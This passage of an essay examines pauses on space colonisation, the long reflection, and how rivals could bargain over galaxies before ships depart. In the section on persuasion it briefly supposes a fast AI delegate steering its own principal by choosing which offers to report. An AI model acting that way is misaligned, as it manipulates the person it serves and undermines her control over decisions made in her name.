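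A group that wanted to break the pause could make the small launch first and the large one from somewhere else. Suppose it secretly sends one self-copying probe to Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light-years away, at half the speed of light. The probe arrives after about nine years and starts building its own swarm. If the swarm keeps to the schedule for Mercury, its growth becomes dramatic about 27 years later and it is complete four years after that. Light from the dramatic growth takes 4.4 years to reach Earth, so by the time astronomers saw it, the swarm would be complete and its owners could be launching ships in every direction.

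Anyone policing a pause would do better to watch for preparations, such as large launchers and tests of self-copying machines, than for departures. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that controls on space weapons are easier to agree while nobody has built or tested them. But self-copying machines would also be extremely useful for mining, building and growing food, so a ban on testing them would mean giving up much more than a ban on sending them to other stars.

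### How long to wait

The best-known proposal for a pause is the long reflection. In *The precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or some other permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. Then they reflect on what they want, and then they set about achieving it. Ord thinks people should be confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming at, though they don't need a complete answer, before each bold step that might fix the future in place, such as colonising space or redesigning human biology.

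MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, with far better technology and scientific understanding than we have. They would live in many different societies and move fairly freely between them, with limits on how powerful any one society could become. If people kept leaving one society for another, that would be some evidence that the second was better.

Estimates of how long all this should take differ by a factor of thousands. Hanson (2021) quotes several in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. Ord suggested centuries or more, the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute said perhaps tens of thousands of years, and Dai said thousands or millions. MacAskill had earlier mentioned a million. These numbers appear to come from how little would be lost by waiting, and nobody seems to have derived any of them from an account of what people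 would do in that time.

The more serious problem with a long pause is that someone is more likely to break it. Suppose ten groups are able to launch, and each has the same small, independent chance of doing so each year. For a 20-year pause to have at least an even chance of surviving, each group's yearly chance has to be below about 1 in 290. For a 10,000-year pause, it has to be below 1 in 140,000, and no government in history has been anywhere near that reliable.

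Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, thinks that a pause would collapse before bad luck could end it. A selfish group will leave if being first to explore the galaxy is worth enough to it. Other groups can predict this and have less reason to wait, so they become more likely to leave too, until everyone knows that the reflection will never finish. This reasoning makes collapse inevitable only if leaving pays even for a group that trusts everyone else to stay. Otherwise, the groups could also settle into waiting because each expects the others to wait. Defence dominance and identical ships make that harder, since the first to leave could then win a great deal and keep it.

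MacAskill is more hopeful about restraint between rivals, because they would have many chances to respond to each other. The United States and China could each promise to build only a certain number of power stations a year, and either could drop the limit if the other cheated. This works because a year's cheating gains only a little and is hard to hide. Rivals could therefore enforce a pause on industry in the solar system by punishing each other's breaches over time. This works less well for a pause on starship departures, which would have to prevent even the first breach because one might be enough to win.

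Stocker considered whether computers might remove the problem by doing the reflecting quickly. By one estimate, all the thinking that humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and a computer the size of a planet could do 10⁴² every second, enough to get through all of it in a millionth of a second. But somebody would have to build the computer first, and he thought this might involve the kind of irreversible choices that the reflection was supposed to examine. People would also have to accept that a computation could do their moral thinking for them.

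Christiano expected this sort of speed to matter a great deal. When he said there would be plenty of time before anyone left the solar system, he meant time as fast-thinking computers would experience it. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours could do 10,000 years of thinking in a decade. In his essay he imagined biological humans having ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation. When a reader asked whether ships would wait that long, he replied that it "might just not be realistic", although he expected strong global coordination before colonisation began.

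His estimate of ten years is much more politically plausible than 10,000, but it is less than a generation, so it fits badly with the slow moral change across generations that he wants. On this timetable, people would either have to accept conclusions that computers had reached for them or do most of their deliberating after the first ships had left.

### Whether a pause would ever end

Hanson mainly objects that a long reflection would need a world government, even if its supporters prefer to call it something else. Ord hopes for as few binding international rules as possible, just enough to keep one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson thinks that might be enough to prevent exceptional events such as nuclear war or pandemics, but that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life. Millions of small choices in the same direction add up, within a few decades, to changes that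 nobody could undo without enormous sacrifice. Preventing such changes for centuries would mean supervising what almost everybody does.

He also thinks the supervision would become permanent. After a few centuries of nothing but discussion, people would be used to a static world, and many would consider it the right way to live. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, any small group could block the change, and the reflection could last forever. Stocker had a similar worry, and asked why people who had managed to run a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. He also argued that only authoritarian institutions could keep people from acting in their own interest for so long, and that setting up such institutions is one of the decisions the reflection was meant to consider first.

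One reader replied to Hanson that he had only shown the long reflection to be unpleasant, and that uncontrolled AI or a ruthless economy of uploads would be worse. Hanson said he would prefer the unconstrained upload economy to an eternal reflection, and he doubted that rules from a long reflection would improve such an economy. This part of the dispute seems to be about values, since several of his critics thought his preferred future would contain very little they cared about.

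Others thought he exaggerated how unnatural a static society would be. Humans lived for tens of thousands of years with hardly any technological change, and many people today vote against new housing. That may answer the claim that nobody would put up with a pause, but it makes his other claim more convincing, because people who are comfortable with a pause are less likely to end it.

The most useful reply distinguished changes that are hard to reverse from changes that are impossible to reverse. A long reflection could allow any number of the first kind and forbid only the second. Hanson answered that this was a matter of degree, since with enough money and coordination people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. He is right about most social change, but once a ship bound for a distant galaxy is far enough ahead, no amount of money will bring it back. A ban on departures therefore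 needs far less supervision than the reflection he attacked, at least while only a few organisations can build starships. If launchers became cheap, the supervision would have to cover everyone who could afford one.

His worry about permanence applies even to a narrow ban. MacAskill partly answers it in *How to make the future better* by recommending that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed, perhaps every 20 years, or after a set amount of computation if most thinking happens on computers. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should lapse after 19 years, so that the dead couldn't govern the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with an interim agreement, started negotiating a permanent one five years later, and brought it into force four years after that.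 Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary.

An expiry date makes a pause less likely to last forever but more likely to end too soon. Suppose five powers must all agree to each renewal, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing each time. The chance of the first renewal would be 59 per cent, and the chance of five renewals in a row, enough to last a century, would be 7 per cent. If three votes out of five were enough, the chance of lasting a century would rise to 96 per cent, but the outvoted powers might launch anyway. In Hanson's case, by contrast, the pause continues until everyone agrees to end it. The parties to any real agreement would have to choose between the risk of ending the pause too soon and the risk of never ending it, and the choice ought to depend on whether they fear a race or stagnation more.

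### Thinking without rivals

A pause is only worth having if people think well during it. Dai doubted that they would, since he suspected that competition had done much to keep human reasoning on track. Christiano replied that they disagreed only in degree. Views could range from the optimistic one, that a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out, to the pessimistic one, that almost everyone goes wrong and progress requires groups to keep splitting up and competing. He saw little evidence for permanent and widespread decline. Many of the scenarios he could think of depended on violence or insecure property, whereas he was imagining a world where everyone had a good life and nobody could take it away.

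Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, since that would require seeing the far future, but he pointed to what was happening around him. In local policy debates, people had started to judge arguments by the race and sex of the speaker. Several people close to him were certain that fraud had decided the 2020 American election, including one he had trusted with a large part of his money. Cable news and social media had also upset people's habits of reasoning without anyone intending it. He asked why Christiano expected nearly everybody to give up bad ideas eventually.

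These examples support Dai less than they seem to. They come from one of the most competitive societies in the world, so they show that competition can fail to correct people and may even make them worse. The examples still count against Christiano's optimism, because he did not explain how people would recover on their own.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that competition teaches people to think carefully. People who have to hunt, trade or fight get quick feedback when they are wrong, and the habits they learn carry over into moral philosophy. Without that feedback, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe, made people look good, or were enforced by punishing doubters. Ending economic growth would make this worse, since people could gain only at one another's expense and would use moral arguments against each other. The essay concludes that reflection should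 happen alongside growth and colonisation, not before them.

Its historical evidence is weak. It cites Japan's centuries of seclusion as a period without any great advance, although the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants in the 1680s, about as early as anyone in Europe. It also claims that universities have been more vulnerable than businesses to ideas that aren't aimed at the truth, which many academics would dispute. Its criticism of migration as a substitute for competition is stronger. People might move in large numbers to a society that lived off its neighbours, such as one that raised no children and relied on immigrants from places that did. And if the rules stopped any country from becoming too powerful, the most attractive societies might have to close their borders, and migration would then reveal very little.

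A reader of that essay added that people often form their deepest moral commitments in response to emergencies. In a long reflection the emergencies would be over, so people might care about different things, and it isn't clear whether that would be better or worse.

Christiano thought the value at stake in bad deliberation was comparable to that in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. He guessed that investment in reducing it was between a tenth and a hundredth of that in alignment. He suggested keeping forms of competition that do little harm, such as countries trying to be the best place to live. He was also inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, so that people couldn't use AI to permanently lock in their present opinions. Dai didn't offer a plan of his own in reply, but complained that almost nobody was studying how to write and enforce such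 rules.

A pause that only kept ships at home would avoid much of this difficulty. Companies would still go bankrupt, governments would still lose elections, and people would still move to places where life was better. But Alice and Bob would also be free to build up their strength for the day the pause ended. If a lead of 1 per cent is enough to win every star, as in Sandberg's model, they would spend the pause competing for that lead and have little attention left for anything else. To keep the benefits of competition and still think freely, they would have to agree in advance that the winner wouldn't take everything.

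## Reaching the bargain before departure

A bargain made before departure only has to cover things that nobody could fix after the ships had left. It can leave open how the universe should be used. Alice could take a million years to decide whether to fill her galaxies with people, telescopes or wilderness, provided she still owned them by then.

### What can't wait

The parties must agree on shares before departure, because under defence dominance whoever reaches a star first can keep it. They also need property rules that cover what counts as a claim, how long an owner can leave a star unused and whether she can sell it. Without such rules, a party promised half the reachable universe would end up in a dispute over which half it had been promised.

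The ships also need limits on conflict. Forethought uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a "nightwatchman state", a government that enforces contracts, protects property, defends its people and does nothing else. On Earth, such a government can punish a thief after the theft. But if one colony conquered another's galaxy, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so the ships would have to take any restraints with them.

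The parties might also want limits on what owners do with their own shares. If Bob planned to run his colonies on slave labour, Alice could object before he left, but she could not stop him from another galaxy. The epilogue to *AI 2040* includes a set of universal rights, although the scenario's supplement on space acknowledges that torture and slavery are hard to define.

Most other questions could wait if the parties agreed on a procedure for answering them, such as a vote, a court or a panel of AI systems they all trusted. Christiano thought something like this could be enough. He said deliberation might not finish until the end of the universe, but he expected people to have thought enough before departure to reach a "grand compromise", after which they could easily keep deliberating separately.

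He was sceptical of a more direct approach, in which everyone would divide up the cosmos straight away and promise to respect each other's property and never fight. He struggled to see how anyone could understand colonisation well enough to draw up a division that all sides would accept. He thought it more realistic to agree on a process of deliberation that could deal with surprises.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that she gets everything within 4 billion light-years and he gets the rest. On Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, if ships can stop from no more than half the speed of light, they will never get beyond that distance, and Bob will have nothing. If they can stop from 99 per cent of the speed of light, he will have about 97 per cent of the galaxies in range. Agreeing to split whatever turns out to be reachable equally would be much safer, but they would still have to decide whether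 to count stars, matter or usable energy, and how to compare a galaxy that ships reach soon with one reached in 10 billion years. A procedure could settle this once people knew more, though Alice and Bob would have to trust whoever ran it.

### Negotiators who think a million times faster

Christiano thought that digital minds, at technological maturity, might think about a million times faster than people. At that speed, a negotiator would experience about 114 subjective years in an hour and about 2,700 in a day. Two such negotiators on opposite sides of the Earth would wait at least 18 subjective hours for each message, so they would do better to meet in one building. If one of them were on Mars, the wait would be about 6 to 42 subjective years.

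Biological people gain nothing from this speed. Alice still needs months or years to change her mind about anything important. If her digital delegate asks her a question and she takes ten minutes to answer, the delegate waits 19 subjective years. She could tell it to stop asking, but then it would make decisions she had wanted to make herself. Fast thinking also can't replace physical measurements, such as how much dust lies between the galaxies.

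Christiano's best guess was that people would quickly reach agreements that protected the shares of those who deliberated slowly. Some people, perhaps many, would then stay on Earth for years or decades while they worked out what to do with their shares. He didn't think this was especially likely, only more likely than any other specific outcome he could describe.

Christiano didn't say what such an agreement would contain. If Alice began with a third of the world's resources, it might reserve a third of all new territory for her, or let Bob's ships develop her third and look after it until she was ready. If Alice's delegate is as capable as Bob's, she could instead join the race at once and expect to win about a third. Bob then has a reason to accept the agreement, because he gives up nothing he could have expected to win and they both avoid the waste of racing. But if her delegate is much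 worse than his, or she has none, Bob can expect to win her third too. Slow deliberators would therefore be safe only if they had fast representatives, or if somebody cared about them for other reasons.

### What each side can gain by trading

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) asks how humanity could reach a future close to the best it could feasibly achieve. One route is for almost everyone to adopt the right values. In the essay "Convergence and Compromise", he and Moorhouse consider another, in which some people have the right values and trade with everyone else. They see no reason why people with better values would be more likely to win a fight, so they expect a future without trade and compromise to be worth much less.

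Trade can help because people want different things. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 how two parties might divide the gains. Each has a payoff that it will get if talks fail, and his solution chooses the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is what a party gets from the deal and d is what it would get without one. Because the formula multiplies the two gains, a deal that leaves either side no better off scores zero, however good it is for the other. Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions. The rule must leave no gains unclaimed, treat parties in the same position alike, and give the same answer whatever scale each party uses for its payoffs. The answer also mustn't change if someone rules out deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway.

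Suppose Alice cares mostly about nearby resources, perhaps because she wants her descendants to stay in touch with Earth. She values all the nearby resources at 0.8 and all the distant ones at 0.2. Bob wants to create as many happy lives as possible, so he values the distant resources, which are far more plentiful, at 0.9 and the nearby ones at 0.1. If talks fail, each expects to get half of both, which is worth 0.5 to each.

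If Alice takes everything nearby and Bob takes everything distant, she gets 0.8 and he gets 0.9. Their gains are 0.3 and 0.4, and this split is the Nash solution because it gives the largest product of gains, 0.12. Also giving Alice a tenth of the distant resources would raise her gain to 0.32 but cut his to 0.31, lowering the product to 0.099.

The answer depends heavily on what would happen without a deal.

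| If talks fail | Without a deal (Alice, Bob) | Nash solution | With the deal (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of everything | 0.5, 0.5 | Alice takes near, Bob takes far | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Each has an even chance of taking everything | 0.5, 0.5 | The same | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Alice gets 80 per cent of everything | 0.8, 0.2 | Alice takes near and 39 per cent of far | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Alice is certain to take everything | 1, 0 | No deal | 1, 0 |

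MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one, and "mostly-great" if it has at least half. If Bob's values were the right ones, the swap would raise the future from 50 to 90 per cent of that value, just enough to count as near-best, even if Alice's share were worth nothing. If Alice's values were right, it would reach 80 per cent.

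A swap like this can make sense even when the parties know little about colonisation. Bob takes the risk that distant galaxies prove unreachable, but on these numbers he should accept unless he thinks the chance of that is above 89 per cent. He would do better with a clause that gave him some nearby stars if the ships could not reach those galaxies.

The example favours trade because Alice and Bob want different places. If they both cared only about distant galaxies, they would have nothing to swap. The payoffs also leave out what each thinks of the other's plans. If Alice were horrified by what Bob meant to do with his galaxies, she might prefer a smaller share if Bob accepted limits on how he used his. That could still be a good trade, but the agreement would be harder to write down and much harder to check.

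### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In the last row of the table, Alice has no reason to negotiate because she already knows that she will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of the most important agreements are possible only before the winner is known. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to build superintelligent AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. Within a country, too, nearly everyone might agree to stop any small group from taking complete control while nobody knows which group it would be.

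The preference for a guaranteed share over a gamble depends on diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share is its square root. A sure 20 per cent is then worth about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. A party with those values would accept any guaranteed share above 4 per cent in place of that gamble. If value is proportional to resources, the sure 20 per cent and the gamble are worth the same.

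After the race, the winner no longer faces a gamble. If it values resources by their square root, keeping everything is worth 1 and giving away a fifth leaves 0.89. Diminishing returns therefore no longer give it a reason to share, though it might still do so out of kindness or because it had made a promise it couldn't break.

People who mainly want comfort for themselves and their families probably have steeply diminishing returns, since a second galaxy would probably add little to their comfort. People who want to create as many happy lives as possible may not, because twice the resources could support twice the lives. The most ambitious parties therefore have the least reason to want a guarantee for its own sake, but they could still gain by offering one to somebody else in return for a larger expected share. Suppose Bob has an 80 per cent chance of winning and values resources in proportion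 to their quantity, while Alice has a 20 per cent chance and values them by the square root of their quantity. The Nash solution gives Alice a certain 11 per cent and Bob 89 per cent. Alice gives up almost half of her expected share, but she prefers the smaller, certain share to the gamble.

Even two parties with proportional values would want an agreement if racing or fighting destroyed part of the prize. If a tenth of it would be lost, a 20 per cent chance of winning the rest is worth 18 per cent of the original prize on average, which is less than a guaranteed 20 per cent share. This adds to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument by giving ambitious parties a reason to settle that doesn't depend on their being cautious.

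The period of ignorance may already be ending in some respects. *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode, considers why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space. It also covers how rivals might fight back, including by jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites. Although launch capacity near Earth is far from control of other galaxies, such a lead could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if they never raced in space. Both would know how a race might go, which could change what each expects to get if talks fail.

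### Talking slowly while the race continues

Christiano worried about the same loss of ignorance on a much shorter timescale. Alice and Bob might start talking before either knows who will end up stronger, and talk at their own pace while their delegates compete at full speed. It may become obvious that one of them is vastly more powerful before they agree on anything. Both would have liked an early promise to treat each other with respect, but the stronger one no longer needs it.

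Christiano thought that reaching a precise agreement quickly would be hard and might take the parties far from the kind of deliberation they wanted. A rushed settlement could also lock in something they would have rejected after another year's thought. He suggested that they might manage a minimal agreement in time, and described two devices for making the rest of the bargain as though nobody had won. He called such approaches "pretty weird" and didn't claim to have solved the problem.

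Alice and Bob could cut themselves off from news of the competition until they have reached a better agreement. Their delegates would have to keep the score secret and would probably have to give Alice and Bob the same living conditions, because Alice could learn a lot from a sudden shortage of food. The delegates also couldn't ask for guidance when the question would reveal who was ahead, which is a serious restriction if competition keeps producing situations that nobody foresaw. Under a related minimal agreement, Alice and Bob would divide the resources long afterwards according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing who was ahead.

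The other device is used after somebody has won. Suppose Alice wins, waits until she has much better technology, and then simulates what Bob would have done if he had won. With enough care, she could make herself unsure whether she had really won or was in a simulation that a victorious Bob was running to find out how generous to be to her. The simulated Bob would be in the same position, so the two could bargain without knowing which of them had the power.

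If Alice values resources at the square root of her share and has an even chance of being the real winner, a policy of keeping everything is worth 0.5 to her and a policy of equal shares is worth 0.71, so she would choose to share. But a real winner who only wanted to keep everything could decline to set up the simulation. It therefore seems most useful to someone who already means to be fair and wants to know what fairness requires, or who made a binding promise before the race ended. The simulated Bob must also be good enough to bargain on the real Bob's behalf, and Bob might reasonably want a say in whether anyone simulates him.

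### How *AI 2040* would divide the universe

*AI 2040* is more specific than most writing on the subject about who might get what. In the scenario's epilogue, people can trade their claims on space for assets on Earth, and there is a plan to give 10 per cent of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement on space raises the possibility of a waiting period before anyone can sell their claims. It also suggests dividing resources in stages, with perhaps 10 per cent distributed immediately, 10 per cent after a century and 10 per cent after a millennium.

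The rules could affect behaviour long before any ship leaves. If people expect shares to follow bargaining power, they will compete for position during the period of rapid AI progress, when they should be cooperating to reduce the risks. The critic who objected to the scenario's permanent inequality thinks tradable claims would have this effect, because people could use money made before the division to buy galaxies afterwards. They would then take reckless bets and resist any safety measure that delayed their profits.

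He compares the scheme to Russia's voucher privatisation in the 1990s. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. He proposes banning people from selling or mortgaging their share of space, as the law already bans selling organs. He also disputes that anyone could be indifferent to a second galaxy. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and might keep their owner alive for about a thousand times as long. If he is right, even selfish people may not have strongly diminishing returns, and a guaranteed small share is less attractive than it looks.

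A complete ban on transfers would also stop Alice and Bob from making their swap. If each received half of the nearby resources and half of the distant ones, they would both remain at 0.5. The critic admits that his ban would block trades that benefit both sides. A narrower rule might let people exchange one part of space for another but not for money or goods on Earth. That would permit the swap and prevent most sales by people who need cash now, though officials would have to watch for disguised sales, such as a galaxy exchanged for a small moon.

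He also suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light-years at the start and leaving each later shell to a future competition or civic process, so that people could correct early mistakes. But a ship travelling at 0.99c would reach the edge of the first shell only about ten years behind a radio message that left Earth at the same moment, so Earth would have about ten years after the launch to allocate the second shell, unless the ship had agreed to stop and wait.

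People could also cheat in later rounds. One reader pointed out that they could clone themselves or raise large numbers of descendants who shared their aims. If 8 billion people had equal shares, someone who made 8 billion copies of himself would take half of the next round. The critic replied that the rules could treat copies as a single person. That would work for exact copies made just before the deadline, but it seems unfair to copies who have lived separate lives for a thousand years, and it wouldn't deal with loyal descendants.

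These schemes all assume that somebody will honour the claims. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that shares in today's AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination. One reply accepts that property rights may not survive but defends taking them seriously as one possibility among many. It argues that nobody will get anything if AI has its own aims, but that AI which does what its developers intended may well leave existing ownership alone, because AI companies have little reason to build systems that redistribute all wealth. This seems a fair argument for planning, but a weak one for letting today's owners set the terms.

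In the discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors said they had sketched specific solutions to show what an answer might look like, but in practice people should mostly be handing such problems to AI systems by then. He agreed that it might be very hard to make AI good enough at philosophy for that. His position is close to Christiano's preference for a procedure over a direct division, and it has the same weakness, since it depends on whether the procedure deserves the trust people place in it.

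### Persuasion

Alice and Bob have to talk to bargain, and talking lets each of them manipulate the other. Christiano described how either might leave out inconvenient facts, make misleading statements or play on the other's fears. This also gives them a reason to become smarter as quickly as possible, since whoever gets ahead can manipulate the other. Alice may have wanted to change slowly and carefully, but she might hand decisions to an AI she doesn't trust if Bob is about to do the same.

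Large differences in thinking speed would make this worse. If Bob's delegate thinks a million times faster than Alice, it has 58 subjective days to plan its reply while she speaks for five seconds. She would be wise to let her own delegate negotiate. But she would then rely on it to tell her about the offers, and by choosing what to tell her, it could steer her as easily as Bob could.

Christiano didn't think anyone could completely separate deliberation from competition here. Alice and Bob could agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation, preferably before either suspected the other of doing so. They could also deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, but then they wouldn't learn from each other, and either might have become hostile by the time they met again. He suggested they might rebuild trust by showing each other parts of their history, or by joining new communities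 created for the purpose. One reader feared a world in which small groups who trusted each other could still think well, but couldn't pass on what they had learned because no outsider would dare to listen.

Any rule against manipulation would also take an advantage away from people who have money for advertising or whose views sound best in a shouting match. Christiano expected them to use that advantage to block the rule while they still had it.

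### Threats

"Convergence and Compromise" treats threats as a separate problem from the other blockers to trade. They are awkward because, under Nash's formula, a party can improve its deal by making failure worse for the other side. The technology that would let Sandberg's defenders destroy resources rather than surrender them would also let people destroy resources to hurt somebody else.

Suppose Alice can easily claim everything nearby and Bob can easily claim everything distant. If they leave each other alone, she gets 0.8 and he gets 0.9, and they have nothing to bargain about. Now suppose Alice threatens to wreck the distant galaxies unless Bob gives her some of them. If he believes her, and she would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, failed talks would leave her with 0.8 and him with zero. Under the Nash solution, she then gets half of the distant resources. This gives her 0.9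 and him 0.45, so he loses more than four times what she gains.

The threat becomes less useful as Alice stands to lose more by carrying it out, and on these numbers it would gain her nothing once wrecking Bob's galaxies meant losing a quarter of the nearby resources. Bob could also make it known that he never gives in to threats, which removes her reason for making one if she believes him. If she doesn't, she may make the threat and carry it out, and the galaxies are lost to everyone. Nash's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the parties always reach a deal. An agreement made before departure would therefore need to rule out threats as well as attacks, before anyone had worked out how much they could gain by making threats.

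### People without a seat

Bargaining rewards people for what they could win or destroy without a deal, so it does little for those who could do neither. Suppose that without a deal, Alice and Bob would each take half of a single kind of resource, and Carol, who has no ships or delegate, would get nothing. If racing for the resource would waste none of it, the Nash bargaining solution gives Carol nothing even if she takes part in the negotiations, because Alice and Bob can't gain by including her.

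If racing would waste a tenth of the resources and all three had to agree to prevent it, the solution would divide the saving equally, giving Alice and Bob 48.3 per cent each and Carol 3.3 per cent. But if Alice and Bob could stop the race without Carol, they would do better to leave her out and keep 50 per cent each.

Carol could represent the citizens of a poor country, people not yet born, or digital minds not yet created. Equal claims for everyone alive would help the first group if powerful governments agreed to them for reasons other than self-interest. Those claims would not help people born after the division unless somebody reserved a share for them, which is one argument for keeping most of the universe unallocated when the first ships leave.

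## Sending copies or models of the people who would decide

If a bargain leaves most questions open, somebody still has to answer them. The owner of a ship can't do this from Earth once the ship is too far away to receive messages, so the comment on Christiano's essay suggests sending the owner too, as an upload or a very good predictive model. Fitting these minds aboard would probably be easier than making them. Nobody can yet copy a human mind, and models of individual people are still unreliable at the kind of decision they would have to make on a ship.

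### Owners alone, or owners with advisers

In the simplest version, each ship carries the minds of a few people, either its owners or the leaders who sent it. Alice, for example, might send an upload of herself to a distant galaxy. The ship stores the upload during the journey, claims the galaxy, builds computers and runs the upload on them. The upload then has Alice's authority over the galaxy and decides what to do with it. If the ship carries a predictive model instead, its control system uses the model to predict what Alice would conclude after, say, fifty years of thought, and acts on the prediction.

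This version leaves out everyone else, so Alice's upload can't argue with Bob, ask her sister's advice or read anything written after the ship left. The comment presents it as the least ambitious form of the idea, since it relies on a few people reaching good decisions by themselves.

A more ambitious plan is for the ship to also carry copies of everyone the owners might want to consult, possibly every living person. Alice's upload could discuss wilderness with copies of farmers and ecologists, or ask ten thousand people to live under a proposed constitution and tell her what they thought. The copies would advise her, but she would still decide. The ship would still lack people born after it left and anything learned on Earth since. The copies could also try to work out what bargain people on Earth would have struck. This would be harder, because separated ships would have to reach the same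 answer.

A simple calculation shows how much advisers might help. Suppose a question has a right answer and each person has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. If 101 people think independently and vote, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, whereas 101 copies of Alice who all think alike will be right 60 per cent of the time. Real people share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Some questions about value may also have no right answer.

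### A share in every ship

Christiano thought people could easily buy a share of every ship, or arrange representation some other way, and put a trusted delegate aboard each. The delegate might be a copy of whichever enhanced upload they would have used to deliberate at home. Some delegates would have a say in running the expedition. Others would only inform whoever was in charge, or take part in acausal cooperation, in which parties who can't communicate each act on their reasoning about what the others will do. He expected the necessary technology to arrive long before the fastest possible ships.

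Buying slices of many ships also spreads the risk of losing one. If Alice owns one ship out of a hundred and each has a 25 per cent chance of failing, she has a 25 per cent chance of getting nothing. If she owns a hundredth of every ship and they fail independently, she'll almost certainly get between 60 and 90 per cent of what she would have had if they had all arrived.

But the slices need a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose Alice owns 49 per cent of a fleet of a hundred ships and Bob owns 51 per cent. Alice controls 49 ships if they travel separately, but none if they share every ship and the majority decides. She would do better to insist on dividing each ship's territory in proportion to ownership, which would also leave her and Bob close enough to keep talking. Christiano's suggestion therefore works best as part of a bargain made before departure.

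### How much the minds would weigh

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a working model of a mouse's brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron. At that rate, an upload of a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or roughly 10¹⁶ bits at the lower end. Human neurons may need more memory than mouse neurons, and nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy requires.

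DNA is a useful benchmark for storage. Researchers showed in 2017 that it could hold about 215 petabytes per gram, so an upload of 10¹⁶ bits stored in DNA would weigh about 6 milligrams. In the table, the size of an upload varies by factors of ten.

| Bits per upload | Weight of one | Weight of eight billion | Number in a 30-gram payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.06 milligrams | 470 kilograms | 520,000 |
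| 10¹⁵ | 0.6 milligrams | 4.7 tonnes | 52,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 6 milligrams | 47 tonnes | 5,200 |
| 10¹⁷ | 58 milligrams | 470 tonnes | 520 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.6 grams | 4,700 tonnes | 52 |

The figures in the last column leave no room for anything else, but Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram machine also has to build a factory. It could easily carry a few owners, but not everyone on Earth. People might share delegates, but even one for every two million people would mean 4,000 delegates. At 10¹⁶ bits each, they would weigh 23 grams in total, most of the payload. Armstrong and Sandberg's 500-tonne machine could carry all eight billion people using less than a tenth of its mass.

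These figures assume that engineers know which details of a brain they can discard. If they don't, they may want to send the whole scan. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain scan would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which would weigh 9 to 13 kilograms if stored in DNA. The best compression they describe shrinks such data by a factor of up to 128, but one person's scan would still weigh 70 to 100 grams, two or three times the entire payload.

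Predictive models of today's kind would add almost no weight to a probe. The transcript of a two-hour interview is about 40 kilobytes, so stored transcripts for eight billion people would weigh about 1.5 milligrams. The language model that reads them would add less than a thousandth of a gram. A probe that can't carry everyone as uploads could therefore carry some sort of model of everyone. The choice between uploads and models depends mainly on how much accuracy the owners would give up.

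Running a mind takes far more equipment than storing one. On the same estimate of 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a human upload would fill the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. The chips would draw several megawatts, while a living brain uses about 20 watts. A small ship would therefore have to carry its minds switched off and build computers for them at the destination, where power would be plentiful. If the computers were as efficient as brains, running eight billion minds would take 160 gigawatts. About 120 square kilometres of perfect solar collectors could supply that at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star.

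### Whether passengers slow the ship

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, argued in 2012 that a group could keep its values while colonising space without expanding more slowly than its rivals. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create large numbers of happy people, and the Locusts only want to spread. The Eudaimonians can travel as fast as the Locusts if they wait until somebody has claimed the most distant galaxies before using resources to create happy lives.

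A self-copying probe already needs an AI system, star maps and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data. Shulman thought instructions for what to do after colonisation might add only a billionth to this and slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then arrive about four days behind the Locusts. Variations in the route and damage from dust would affect the arrival time much more.

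Hanson replied that this could work for a group that controlled much of the initial frontier, but that competing as hard as everyone else first would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person with that much patience. Another commenter questioned whether anyone would pay for a probe that also created happy lives when one that only copied itself would be simpler. Shulman thought the opposite, because a launch would take enormous effort and people would struggle to get excited about sending out Locusts.

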